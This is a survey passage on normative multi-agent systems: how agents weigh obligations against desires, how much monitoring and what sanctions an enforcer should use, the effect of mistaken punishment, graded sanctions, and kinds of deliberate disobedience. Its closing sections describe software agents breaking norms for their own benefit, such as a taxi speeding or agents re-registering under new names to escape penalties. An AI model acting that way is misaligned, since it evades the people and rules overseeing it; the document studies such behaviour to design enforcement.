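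In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference and wants a good hotel. It is obliged to limit its spending, so it can have an expensive flight or a good hotel, but not both. A secretary has already booked an expensive flight. If the agent ranks obligations above desires, it accepts the limit and settles for a cheap hotel. If it ranks desires above obligations, it takes the good hotel and overspends.

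Socially responsible BOID agents do not always fulfil their obligations. One of the types that Broersen and colleagues call social ranks earlier intentions above obligations, so an agent of this type that has planned to attend a conference will go even if it ought to visit its mother-in-law that weekend. Yan and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they regard socially responsible agents as an example of regimentation on the grounds that they always fulfil their obligations.

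These priorities don't depend on amounts or probabilities. A valve agent that put obligations first would run the flow test whether it cost 3 or 3,000, even without a sanction. An agent that put its desire for speed first would skip the test however large the fine. The designer could add a stronger desire to avoid fines, but the agent would then treat a 1% risk of a fine the same as a 90% risk. Broersen and colleagues left weighing gains and losses to later research.

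Settling each conflict as it comes up can also be a mistake. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example in which Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris, and cannot do both. If Al decides not to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. This duty arises only after Al chooses, yet failing to warn Bob might do more damage than failing to do the task. A fuller version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of consequences before choosing one. How it should choose remained open; suggestions included picking at random and picking the set that satisfies the most desires, but Broersen and colleagues admitted that all had drawbacks.

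Criado raises the more basic objection that it may be impossible to find one order that gives satisfactory answers in every situation when the environment changes and actions have uncertain results. Criado proposes that the agent instead compute a new order as circumstances change, based on how well its norms fit together with its beliefs and goals.

BOID also stops before the stage where most of the uncertainty about actions arises. It was designed to choose goals, which a standard planner then pursues, as Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts explain in *BOID* (2022). For example, an agent that decides to fill a bottle correctly still has to find a way to do it.

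### Choosing the plan that violates least

In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues present Nu-BDI, which applies norms to the choice of plan. In their example, software assistants support emergency teams during a flood. One plan is to seal off a high-risk area, evacuate the people in it and send in the emergency services. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the emergency services to come from nearby.

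A Nu-BDI agent attaches restrictions to the individual steps of a plan, such as which areas may receive evacuees. Earlier designs might have rejected the whole plan because one version of it would break a norm. To set these restrictions, the agent must track what earlier steps change. In the example, sealing off one area makes the next one unsafe, so moving people there would violate the prohibition even if the area was safe when the plan began.

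Sometimes no version of the plan can reach the goal without violating a norm. The agent then permits selected violations, adding more only as needed, and ranks the possibilities by utility. Yan and colleagues summarise this as choosing the plan that violates the norms least.

The ranking relies on the assumption that actions always succeed. Meneguzzi and colleagues made this assumption because existing belief-desire-intention architectures had no probabilistic model of failure, so their agents judge plans only by their intended effects. Suppose one evacuation route breaks no norm if all goes well, but has a 40% chance of leaving people in an unsafe area. Another route is reliable but certain to break a minor reporting rule. The agent would prefer the first route because its model doesn't include the 40% risk.

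Such an agent may be easier to deter than a better-informed one. Suppose the valve agent weighed sanctions using the inequality above, but believed that careful filling always worked and careless filling never did. It would run the flow test for a sanction of about 3.5, although under the true probabilities the test is justified only if the sanction reaches 8.8. It would then be unable to explain the bad bottles it still produced.

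The inequality allows only two choices, care or no care. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues add a third, doing something else. Their agent can take the train to work, but must buy a ticket or risk a fine. The ticket costs 1, and the anticipated fine, which reflects both the amount and the chance of getting caught, is 1.5. The agent also adjusts the ticket price according to how much it values spending on public services. It buys a ticket if it counts the price as half, but travels without one if it counts the price as double. If driving is cheaper than both the ticket and the anticipated fine, the agent drives. A higher fine could therefore reduce fare-dodging by making passengers drive instead, which a transport company would not want.

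Winikoff and colleagues let the designer use rough comparisons, such as "fast" and "medium cost", without converting everything into a single number. The agent doesn't have to multiply the fine by the probability of getting caught, and they point out that people tend not to do this either. The disadvantage is that someone has to decide how the anticipated fine should change when, say, the number of inspectors doubles.

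Uncertain outcomes are harder for this method to handle. To obey a ban on a state of the world, an agent must predict which actions will bring that state about, which ordinary belief-desire-intention platforms can't do. Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding an action instead, so "do not be on the train without a ticket" becomes "do not board without a ticket". This often works, but it would turn a rule against overfilling bottles into a ban on ever opening the valve.

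### Norms that may not apply

An agent may also be unsure whether a norm applies to its situation. Criado, Argente and colleagues designed n-BDI agents for this case in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*. Each belief and desire has a certainty or strength between 0 and 1. In their example, a norm with no sanction or reward requires a fireman to abandon a rescue if it becomes too risky.

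The fireman first estimates how important the norm is, a quantity they call its salience. Three experts rate it at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others, and arrives at 0.64 instead of the plain average of 0.58. It is 50% sure that the rescue is risky and fully certain that it is acting as a fireman. Multiplying these gives the norm's relevance:

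0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32

The multiplication assumes that the three factors are independent.

The fireman then works out its willingness to comply. It considers the consequences it expects from obeying, and averages how much it wants each one, weighted by probability. It does the same for disobeying and subtracts. Leaving the building is certain to follow from obeying but has no value in itself, while the fireman's own survival has a value of 1 and a probability of 0.5. Staying likewise has no value in itself, but offers a 25% chance of saving another victim, also valued at 1. The calculation is:

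0.5/(1 + 0.5) − 0.25/(1 + 0.25) = 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13

This exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the fireman forms a desire to leave, with a strength of 0.32 × 0.13, or about 0.04. In the example, even this weak desire is enough for the fireman to abandon the rescue. The relevance of the norm affects only the strength of the desire, not the comparison with the threshold, so the fireman would have been just as willing to comply if it had thought the rescue only 10% likely to be risky.

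Criado and colleagues let an agent be unsure whether a norm applies and what further consequences obeying it will have, but they assume that an agent that tries to comply will succeed. For example, an n-BDI valve agent could be unsure whether an order had arrived, but it would assume that a careful fill would work. For simplicity, they also assume that enforcement is perfect, although they note that an agent could use the real probabilities of punishment and reward if it knew them.

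The averaging also means that a small reward for obeying can make an agent less willing to obey. Suppose the fire service offers a reward for leaving, which the fireman values at 0.1 and is certain to receive. The average for obeying becomes (0.5 + 0.1)/(1 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.24, because the reward is worth much less than survival and lowers the average. Willingness falls from 0.13 to 0.04, below the threshold, and the fireman stays in the burning building. Adding up the weighted values without dividing by the total probability would avoid this, because the reward would then raise willingness from 0.25 to 0.35.

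## How much monitoring is worth its cost, and what do mistaken sanctions do?

The compliance condition gives the smallest sanction that makes care worthwhile for a given sensor. The plant's operator also decides how often to check, and every check costs money. Checks can also be mistaken, so more monitoring means more sanctions for agents that did nothing wrong.

### The price of detection

Fagundes and colleagues studied the enforcer's costs in their 2014 simulations of agents on one-way lanes. The agents knew their own position but not each other's, so only the direction rules kept them out of each other's way. Ten agents were in the lanes at any time, and each simulation ran for a million time steps. The enforcer's monitoring cost rose exponentially with the detection rate and the number of agents, and each sanction cost it another 0.05 reward units. Its income came from the penalties.

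The enforcer made a profit at detection rates up to about 9% per time step, with the largest profit at 3%. A likely reason is that agents under light monitoring break the rules often and pay fines, whereas strict monitoring deters them and leaves the enforcer with high monitoring costs and few fines. The size of the profit is hard to interpret because Fagundes and colleagues give the penalty as 0.1 reward units in one place and 1.0 in another.

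An enforcer funded by fines earns the most when agents still break the rules fairly often. Fagundes and colleagues warn that at 3%, the most profitable detection rate, so many agents may travel the wrong way that the norms no longer coordinate anyone. They therefore suggest that the designer first decide how many coordination problems are acceptable, and then look for a detection rate that stays within this limit and pays for itself. They don't name a best rate or report how many coordination problems occurred at each one, so their results cover the cost of monitoring much better than its benefit.

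A small increase in monitoring can switch an agent from breaking a norm to following it. Li and colleagues simulated a driver who crosses a small grid and may park once on the way. A legal space is worth 20, and an illegal space is worth 50 if undetected and −100 if detected. At a detection rate of D, illegal parking is worth 50(1 − D) − 100D on average, which equals 20 when D is 0.2. The driver didn't know the rate and had to learn from experience. After a million trips at each rate, its preference switched from the illegal space to the legal one at a rate of about 0.22.

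For this driver, raising the detection rate from 5% to 15%, or from 30% to 100%, would cost the enforcer money without changing the driver's choice. With many drivers who value the illegal space differently, compliance would rise more gradually. The threshold was clear for only one of the two learning methods that Li and colleagues tried. A driver using the other method wavered between the spaces even when there was no monitoring and the illegal space was plainly better, and they could not explain why.

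Agents respond to the detection rate they expect, so their mistakes about it also affect how much monitoring an enforcer needs. In *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information* (Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes, 2014), eleven agents learned to park under detection rates from 0% to 100%, and then all moved to a world where the rate was 50%. Agents that expected less monitoring received sanctions they hadn't anticipated, while those that expected more received exactly the reward they expected, because they avoided illegal parking and never discovered that the rate was lower. An enforcer could therefore monitor new agents closely at first, then monitor them less once they have formed their habits.

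The saving would last only as long as agents neither experiment nor share what they learn. The drivers in Li and colleagues' simulations did experiment, picking a random move about one time in ten. But the simulations tested only a change from no monitoring to complete monitoring, which the drivers noticed within a few trips. They don't show how long the drivers would have taken to notice the opposite change.

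### An enforcer that learns where to look

An enforcer can also learn from its own records. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, give the example of New York City, which used data to predict where landlords had illegally divided up their buildings. The share of followed-up cases in which inspectors found conditions bad enough to order people out rose from 13% to more than 70%. These rates cover only inspected buildings, so they don't measure conditions in the buildings that no inspector visits.

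Che and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem. The world switches at random between a high-risk state, in which agents get chances to break a rule, and a low-risk state, in which they get none. The enforcer can't see which state the world is in. Catching a violation proves the risk is high, and checking for a while without catching anything suggests it is low. If the enforcer stops checking, its estimate of the risk drifts back to the long-run average.

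A short-sighted enforcer checks only when the harm it expects to prevent exceeds the cost of the check. If checking costs 2 units an hour and unchecked violations do 10 units of harm an hour when the risk is high, it checks only when the probability of high risk is above 20%. Che and colleagues proved that in the long run this enforcer does no better than one that ignores its records.

- If the risk is high 10% of the time, the short-sighted enforcer sooner or later stops checking. Its estimate settles at 10%, and it never checks again. An enforcer without records would never have checked either.
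- If the risk is high 40% of the time, an enforcer without records always checks, at a cost of 2 an hour. The short-sighted one eases off when a quiet spell brings its estimate down to 20%. But at that point the harm it risks is 20% of 10, or 2 an hour, which is exactly what it saves.

A better policy is to keep checking at a low level during quiet periods, partly to find out whether the risk has returned. This also deters violations. Agents facing a short-sighted enforcer increase their violations until checking is barely worthwhile. If they know the enforcer also wants data, they expect more checks and violate less. This advantage disappears if the agents can see the same detection records as the enforcer, because they can then work out how closely it is watching at any moment.

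The model has no false alarms, so it doesn't cover an enforcer whose sensor gives wrong readings. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* presents a monitor that selects what to observe and then judges compliance from these incomplete observations.

### Fewer checks and larger sanctions

The operator can also save money by checking less often and raising the sanction. In the previous section's example, the operator checked every bottle, and a sanction of 8.8 was just enough to make the valve agent careful.

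Now let the operator check a random half of the bottles and double the sanction to 17.6. The careful agent's chance of a report falls from 13.5% to 6.75%, and the careless agent's from 47.5% to 23.75%. The difference between them halves, but each report costs twice as much, so care is still just worth the 3 that the flow test costs. The average burden on the careful agent also stays the same, at about 1.2 per bottle. The operator has halved the monitoring bill without any loss of compliance, and can continue in the same way:

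| Share of bottles checked | Sanction per report | Sanctions on a careful agent per 1,000 bottles | Of these, mistaken | Average burden per bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.8 | 135 | 45 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 17.6 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 88 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 882 | 1.35 | 0.45 | 1.2 |

The economist Gary Becker made this argument about crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He added up three losses to society: the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. If offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average punishment, then halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine reduces the cost of policing but leaves the number of offences, the harm and the total punishment unchanged. Becker concluded that with such offenders, society would lose least by pushing the chance of conviction close to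 zero and making the punishment correspondingly severe.

Polinsky and Shavell's survey of the economics that followed, *law, public enforcement of* (2008), adds that society should then accept some violations it could have deterred. Under perfect deterrence, the last people deterred would have gained almost as much from the offence as others would have lost. Letting them offend does almost no net harm and reduces enforcement costs.

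### Limits of severe sanctions

A sanction of 882 works only if the agent has at least 882 to lose. If the valve agent can lose at most 20 per report, the operator has to check at least 44% of the bottles to make it careful. If it can lose at most 5, even checking every bottle with this sensor won't be enough, because the sanction would still have to be at least 8.8.

One way around this is to sanction careless acts instead of bad outcomes. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it when the tank bursts. Since most substandard tanks don't burst, the fine for using one can be much smaller than the fine for a burst. At the filling station, a reliable log of flow tests would let the operator sanction each skipped test, and a sanction of 3 would be enough. But the operator has to know which acts count as careful, and an agent could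 run the test and ignore the result.

Large, rare sanctions are also a gamble. With one bottle in 100 checked, a careful agent has about a 26% chance of getting through 1,000 bottles without a sanction and a 74% chance of losing at least 882. Becker saw no objection to the gamble if offenders dislike risk, because it would then deter them even more. Polinsky and Shavell disagree. They count the risk as a loss to those who bear it, so they think the best fine may be well below the maximum. Their argument concerns people who commit harmful acts, but a sensor with false alarms makes careful agents bear the risk too. A single mistaken sanction could bankrupt a small firm whose software trades in a marketplace, though the risk may not matter to a plant that owns its valve agent and uses the sanction only as a score.

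Offenders may even like risk. Becker reported that judges commonly believed the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and statistical work on seven serious crimes in the United States usually supported this view. In his theory, this means offenders prefer a gamble to a sure loss of the same average size. Cutting detection and raising the fine would then lead to more offences.

Mistaken sanctions can also drive careful agents away. Suppose an outside contractor runs the valve agent and receives 4 for each bottle. Taking care costs 3 for the test and an average of 1.2 in sanctions, a total of 4.2, so the contractor would do better to leave. If the sensor never raised a false alarm, a sanction of 8.3 would be enough, the average burden of sanctions would fall to 0.75, and the contractor would stay. Changing the mix of checks and sanctions would not help the contractor, because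 the average burden is the same in every row of the table. The operator has to pay more or buy a better sensor. Polinsky and Shavell list this discouragement among the harms of mistaken convictions, and note that when liability depends on fault, people may also take excessive precautions to avoid a wrong verdict.

People may refuse to apply a severe sanction. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries might be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very high, so that convictions become more expensive as the fine rises. He also allowed that society might object if a few offenders paid an enormous fine while others, equally guilty, paid nothing. In a multi-agent system where agents decide on each other's sanctions, an evaluator might well hesitate to impose a sanction of 882 when one report in three is wrong.

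### What people do when punishment is unreliable

These formulas also omit the trust that agents may lose in the enforcer or in each other. The best evidence on this comes from experiments with people. Salahshour, Oberhauser and Smerlak (2022), in *The cost of noise*, recruited 320 people online to play a game in groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, each player received 10 units and could put any number of them into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Each unit contributed therefore returned only half a unit to its giver, although the group did best if everyone gave everything.

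After seeing what the others had given, players could pay to fine them. In the control groups, each unit spent on punishment took 3 units from its target. In the other groups the amount was random, ranging from 2 to 4, 1 to 5, or 0 to 6. The average was always 3, so a risk-neutral player had no reason to behave differently.

The players did behave differently. In the control groups they earned 10.1 units per round on average, about what they would have had if nobody had given anything or punished anyone. In the groups with the most random fines they earned 5.6, or 45% less. The share of players who gave at least 8 of their 10 units fell from 62% to 31%, and many settled on giving about half. The chance that a player punished someone in a given round rose from 35% to 53%, and average spending on punishment rose from 1.95 to 2.8 units.

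Much of this punishment was counterproductive. Some players fined people who had contributed more than they themselves had, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Average spending on it rose from 0.42 to 0.93 units. When Salahshour and colleagues accounted for who punished whom, the remaining link between randomness and contributions was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that randomness reduced contributions mainly by changing how people punished. The researchers offer two possible explanations: people take more risks when they face losses, and unfair fines make them angry and spiteful. But they did not design the experiment to test either.

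These fines were unpredictable in size, but the experimenters did not redirect them to the wrong person, so the results concern erratic sanctions more than mistaken ones. The evidence on erratic sanctions is also mixed. Salahshour and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Walker and Halloran and by Duersch and Servátka, which suggested that uncertain punishment affects neither cooperation nor people's readiness to punish. They also cite Baker, Harel and Kugler, who argued from an experiment that uncertainty makes people more law-abiding. Walker and Halloran used one-shot games, which may have left no time for resentment to build up.

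*Consensual punishment does not promote cooperation in the six-person prisoner's dilemma game* (van Miltenburg, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2017) is a better source on punishment that actually hits the wrong people. Each player had 20 units and gave either all or none of them. Each player had a 20% chance of seeing any other player's choice reversed, and everyone knew this. Giving 20 units returned only 8 to the giver, so a player gained 12 by refusing. A punisher could pay 2 units to take 6 from another player.

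The calculation is similar to the one for the valve agent. Without errors, three punishers take 18 from a player who refuses, which is more than the 12 gained by refusing. With errors, they take an average of 14.4 from a player who refuses and 3.6 from one who gives. Refusing then raises the average penalty by only 10.8, which is less than the gain of 12, so the player does better by refusing. Restoring the deterrent requires a fourth punisher.

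Van Miltenburg and colleagues tested whether a vote would help. If three players have to agree before a punishment takes effect, three punishers take only 0.14 on average from a player who gives, but they also take less from one who refuses, 9.2 instead of 14.4. When punishment required wider agreement, people cooperated more and earned more in the experiment without errors, but cooperated less in the one with errors. Under every punishment rule, people who faced errors earned less than they did in the same game without punishment.

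This result is discouraging for enforcement, but it isn't settled. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report that Ambrus and Greiner ran a very similar experiment and found that voting on punishment improved cooperation both with and without errors.

Another remedy is to let only one person punish. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) tested this with 240 students in groups of five, who stayed together for 30 rounds. Four members of each group could contribute to a common fund, and the fifth shared in the benefits. In half the groups the contributors could punish each other, and in the other half only the fifth member could punish. Everyone in a group saw the same reports of what each contributor had given, and these reports were right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time.

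Unreliable reports reduced contributions in the second half of the experiment, whether contributors punished each other or a central punisher did it. Contributors often punished people who had cooperated. A central punisher rarely did, but this did not lead to more cooperation. When reports were right 75% of the time, contributors who could punish each other punished much more in the early rounds, but they also kept contributing for longer. Each combination of punisher and accuracy had only eight groups, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

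The results on antisocial punishment apply most directly to systems that include people, because a valve agent that maximises its expected payoff does not punish out of spite. But the arithmetic of van Miltenburg and colleagues applies to any agent that responds to incentives.

### Simulated societies with noise or tight budgets

Agents without feelings can also get stuck in mutual punishment. *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, by Anagnou, Polani and Salge, reports this in a simulation of evolving agents that eat from a shared supply of food. Each agent inherits three numbers, which set how much it eats, how much eating it tolerates in others, and how severely it punishes those that exceed that amount. A punisher suffers a tenth of the damage it inflicts. Agents that run out of energy die, and those that store enough reproduce, with occasional mutations. In the noisy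 version, each agent's eating, tolerance and punishment vary at random around its inherited numbers.

Without noise, punishment surged at the start, then died down as the agents settled on similar levels of eating, and the population grew into the thousands. With noise, populations typically stayed at around 20 with the same food supply, and the agents ate more greedily and kept punishing each other. Anagnou and colleagues explain that an agent that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to eat less. In terms of the compliance condition, the false-alarm rate has come close to the detection rate.

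The simulation added noise to all three traits at once, so it can't show how much of the damage came from erratic punishment and how much from erratic eating. To the researchers' surprise, evolution did not remove the noise, even though populations that happened to start with little of it did better. One possible reason is that a single agent gains little from behaving more predictably when the agents around it are still erratic.

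Even accurate observers can fail to enforce a norm if they run out of money. Mahmoud, Miles and Luck (2016), in *Cooperation Emergence under Resource-Constrained Peer Punishment*, simulated 1,000 agents that learn from experience. In each round, an agent has four chances to break a norm. Each violation earns it 3 and costs every other agent 1. Its neighbours on the network always see what it does. They can fine it 9, which costs them 2, and can also fine neighbours who don't punish violators.

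If each agent can spend 12 units a round on punishment, it can impose six of these fines. With the agents arranged in a ring, the norm held when each had up to 12 neighbours and collapsed when each had more. The agents were still willing to punish, but they used up their budgets on the first few violations and could not punish the rest.

Mahmoud and colleagues then had each agent divide its remaining budget by its number of neighbours, and spend more than this share on fining neighbours with worse records than average and less on those with better ones. The norm now held at every neighbourhood size they tried, up to 18. A single fine could be smaller than the gain from breaking the norm, but fines from many neighbours added up. The difference was greater in networks where a few agents have very many neighbours, where the budget needed fell from at least 50 units with fixed fines to 4 with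 divided ones.

Becker's argument favors a few large fines over many small ones because catching offenders is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues' agents observe each other for free but incur a cost when they punish. If a fine twice as large costs twice as much to impose, imposing it half as often saves nothing. Small fines from many observers would probably also soften the effect of mistakes, as long as the observers don't all make the same ones, but Mahmoud and colleagues' agents never make any.

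## Why should sanctions be graded, and when should a violation be excused?

A fine gives an agent a reason to take care, but it doesn't help when the violation came from a clogged valve or from not knowing how to fill a bottle. Graded sanctions differ in kind as well as size, so an enforcer can choose among them and save the severe ones for serious or repeated violations.

### Kinds of sanction

Nardin and colleagues classify sanctions along six dimensions, using the electricity market in which John, Joseph and Mary sell their solar power. The dimension with the most values is purpose:

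- **Punishment.** A regulator fines an energy provider between 1% and 5% of its monthly profit for a power cut.
- **Reward.** John and Mary thank Joseph for suggesting that they sell their power together.
- **Incapacitation.** The regulator bars a broker from signing new contracts for up to 30 days. Regimentation would block the broker permanently.
- **Guidance.** John and Joseph advise Mary to have her solar panel serviced regularly.
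- **Enablement.** A broker that performed well last year may now trade 24 hours a day instead of eight.

Punishment and reward affect what an agent wants to do, while the other three affect what it is able to do. If Mary didn't know that panels need servicing, a larger fine would not have kept hers running, but the advice might have. Cleaning the valve, one of the filling plant's five sanctions, also affects what an agent is able to do.

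The other dimensions have two values each. Some of the examples come from the following year, when John has to drop out because his mother has had a heart attack, and his friend George supplies the power instead.

| Dimension | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Formal: the regulator fines a provider | Informal: customers complain about a broker to other people |
| Locus | Other-directed: John and Joseph ask Mary for compensation | Self-directed: Mary blames herself |
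| Mode | Direct: a customer leaves the broker | Indirect: Joseph warns others about Mary, who may then avoid her |
| Polarity | Negative: Mary has to pay compensation | Positive: the neighbours praise George |
| Discernability | Noticeable: the neighbours thank George in person | Unnoticeable: John and Joseph trust Mary less but don't tell her |

John and Joseph's lower trust in Mary is a change in their image of her, which is each person's own assessment from direct experience. Reputation is an assessment that people share, so a bad reputation can deter potential partners who have never met Mary.

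Nardin and colleagues note that someone may prefer an unnoticeable sanction to avoid retaliation. But such a sanction is a poor deterrent, because the target can't easily connect it with what they did. They also describe simulations by Andrighetto and Villatoro in which a fine promoted compliance better when it came with a message that a norm existed and that others in the group cared about it.

### Stopping an agent from going further

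An agent that has already broken a norm can often make the violation worse, and a graded sanction gives it a reason not to. If a library charges €5 for any late book, a borrower who is one day late saves nothing by returning it before the end of the year. The economist Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, called the missing incentive marginal deterrence. In his example, a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars "had just as well take $5,000".

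Suppose a driver in a 50 km/h zone gains 12 by driving at 60 and 18 by driving at 100, and the police catch one speeding driver in ten. A flat fine of 100 costs the driver 10 on average, leaving a net gain of 2 at 60 km/h and 8 at 100 km/h, so the driver chooses 100. If the fine for driving at 100 km/h rises to 200, the driver loses 2 on average at that speed and slows to 60.

A flat fine of 200 would have stopped this driver from speeding. But a driver who gained 10 more at either speed would still choose 100 km/h. Marginal deterrence therefore matters when the sanction for a minor violation does not deter every agent.

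Graded sanctions also matter when agents break norms by accident. Suppose an agent controlling a valve that fills milk bottles notices that a bottle is overfull. It has already incurred the sanction, and if the sanction is the same however overfull the bottle is, the agent gains nothing by closing the valve before the milk overflows.

This also limits Becker's case for severe fines, because an enforcer that imposes the maximum for a small violation has no harsher penalty left for a large one. Similarly, once the courier robot had permanently lost access to the lift, the operator could no longer use the ban as a threat. Stigler concluded that the penalty and the chance of detection should both increase with the size of the offence, so an enforcer can grade its monitoring as well as its fines.

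### One bad bottle and three in a row

Stigler compared setting penalties to a statistical problem in which the enforcer estimates a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of their behaviour, and a longer record gives a better estimate. A first offender may have broken the law almost by accident and be very unlikely to do it again.

Bayes' rule shows how much better. In the compliance example, a bottle misses the permitted range with probability 0.1 if the valve agent takes care and 0.5 if it doesn't. A bad bottle is then five times as likely from a careless agent, so the operator should multiply the odds that the agent is careless by five. After three bad bottles in a row, the calculation is:

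**odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (0.5/0.1)³ = odds beforehand × 125**

If the operator began with even odds that the agent was careless, the odds are now 125 to 1. If experience instead suggests that only one agent in 20 is careless, the probability of carelessness is 21% after one bad bottle, 57% after two and 87% after three. An operator who treated every first violation as carelessness would then be wrong about four times in five.

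Sanctions graded by frequency should depend on the rate of violations or a recent run of them, not on a lifetime total, because good bottles are also evidence about the agent. If a careful agent fills a bottle correctly 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time, the careful agent is 1.8 times as likely to produce each good bottle. Three bad bottles out of ten are only about twice as likely to come from the careless agent as from the careful one. A rule that imposes a severe sanction at the third violation, counted over a lifetime, would severely sanction even a careful agent after 30 bottles on average.

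Monitoring errors weaken the evidence further. With the sensor from the same example, three reports in a row favour carelessness by about 44 to 1 instead of 125 to 1.

This assumes that the bad bottles have independent causes, but a clogged valve can spoil several in a row. Suppose that 5% of the time the valve is so clogged that every bottle misses the range whatever the agent does, and that each clog lasts for at least the three bottles. The overall chance of a bad bottle can still be 10% with care and 50% without. But a careful agent now produces three bad bottles in a row about 5% of the time, and a careless one about 15% of the time. The run is only about three times as likely with a careless agent, so it is weaker evidence of carelessness than a single bad bottle, which is five times as likely.

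The operator can deal with this by cleaning the valve after the first or second violation and restarting the count. If bad bottles keep appearing, a clog is less likely to be the cause. This is a good reason to try repairs before punishment, even when the operator already suspects the agent.

### Mild first responses

A mild first response also does less harm when the monitor is wrong. Suppose the operator replaces the sanction of 8.8 per report with a graded scheme for each set of three bottles. The first two reports in a set lead only to warnings, but a third leads to a sanction of 86. A careful agent receives this sanction in about one set in 400, and a careless agent in about one in nine. If the agent must choose between testing the flow for all three bottles and testing it for none, 86 is just enough to make it careful. A careful agent's average sanction falls from 1.2 to 0.07 per bottle.

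Predictable leniency encourages a first offence. An agent that can decide bottle by bottle would always skip the first test, because one report leads only to a warning. It would test before the second bottle only if the sensor had reported the first, and before the third only if the sensor had reported both earlier bottles. It would therefore test fewer than one bottle in five, so the operator's leniency protects careful agents but gives them little reason to stay careful.

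Part of the problem is that the agent gets a clean record after every third bottle. A longer-lasting record would make the first warning a stronger deterrent, because the agent would stay closer to a severe sanction for longer. The operator could also attach a small fine to the first report. Any fine and the damage to the agent's record must together amount to a loss of at least 8.8 for the agent, or it will still skip the test.

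A longer record of violations does not help if the agent can discard it. In an open marketplace, software that returns under a new name after each violation can have every one treated as a first offence. Even if agents keep their names, 1,000 agents that each use up one free violation commit 1,000 violations in total. Designers who use escalating penalties for agents that run on language models also have to consider these problems.

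### Evidence from shared forests and fisheries

The best-known argument for graded sanctions comes from communities that share a resource, such as a forest, a fishery or an irrigation system. In 1990 the political scientist Elinor Ostrom proposed eight principles that seemed to characterise communities that had long managed such resources successfully. One was graduated sanctions, under which other users, or officials who answer to the users, are likely to penalise rule-breakers according to the seriousness and context of the offence.

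Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 77 later cases. Only 36 contained enough information about graduated sanctions. Of the 20 communities with graduated sanctions, 13 managed their resource successfully, compared with 4 of the 16 without them.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Cox and colleagues called the principle only "moderately well supported". The evidence was much stronger for having monitors who were users or accountable to users. The comparison also can't show that graduated sanctions caused the success, since a well-run community may be better at both sanctioning and everything else. Three Indian communities in one comparison all had graduated sanctions on paper, but only the successful one applied them strictly. Critics quoted in the review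 argue that close-knit communities may not need sanctions at all. In a district of western Zimbabwe, for example, people preferred to spend their time negotiating agreements about water.

Historical records support graduated sanctions less well. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) studied the rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, whose average recorded lifespans ranged from about 150 years in England to more than 330 in the Netherlands. The share of graduated sanctions was 7% in the Netherlands, 1% in Spain and zero in England. In the Netherlands and Spain, most rules had no written sanction.

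Some of the Dutch rules were clearly graded. In 1621 the common of Exel charged people who kept too many sheep 6 stuivers per extra sheep for a first offence and double for a second, and left the third penalty to be decided later. In 1806 Raalterwoold fined people who collected manure 2 gulden for a first offence, 6 for a second, and 12 for each one after that. In the Dutch common that used graduated sanctions most, many of those sanctions dealt with immediate threats to crops and livestock, such as neglected fences and unburied animals.

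Spanish commons more often varied the penalty according to who broke the rule or when, which De Moor and colleagues call differentiated sanctioning. For example, a penalty could depend on whether the offence happened by day or at night, and officials sometimes paid more than ordinary users. Enforcers could also be penalized for not enforcing the rules. In Raalterwoold in 1704, sworn members who failed to report certain offences owed four times the offender's fine.

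These records cover only formal sanctions. Neighbours may have first given an informal warning about an extra sheep, which nobody would have recorded, so enforcement may have been more graded than the rules suggest. The study also has no comparison group of commons that failed early, but it shows that a common can last for centuries without a written scale of penalties.

*Learning from regulatory failure*, a more recent experiment by DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, examined warnings and hearings, which Ostrom's successful communities often used before penalties. In it, 288 students managed a simulated shared resource for real money. Some groups began with a system in which members could punish each other but not talk. Half the groups later received guidance on restorative justice, which included discussing whether and why to use sanctions.

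With this guidance, groups that had experienced bad enforcement learned to coordinate their sanctions and cooperated better. Without it, they tended to abandon sanctions or build cruder systems. The guidance involved much more than milder first penalties, so the experiment is more direct evidence for discussing sanctions than for grading them.

### Deliberate violations

The frequency and seriousness of violations don't show why an agent broke a norm. Slavkovik and colleagues use "disobedience" for intentional violations and distinguish four kinds, each of which calls for a different response.

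In direct disobedience, the agent breaks a norm for its own benefit and either hopes to avoid the sanction or considers the benefit worth it. An example is a driverless taxi that speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner. The institution should sanction the taxi and check whether its own monitoring needs to improve.

If the same taxi speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency, it has a justified exception. So does a robot guide dog that refuses to lead its owner across the street on a green light because a car is running a red light. The institution records the violation but waives or reduces the sanction, and leaves the norm unchanged.

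People who engage in civil disobedience break a norm in order to change it. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a social media platform that bans images of female nipples, even in videos about breast cancer checks or breastfeeding. Activists post such images openly and accept that the platform will ban them. By default the institution still imposes the sanction, but it also passes the protest to whoever reviews the norms.

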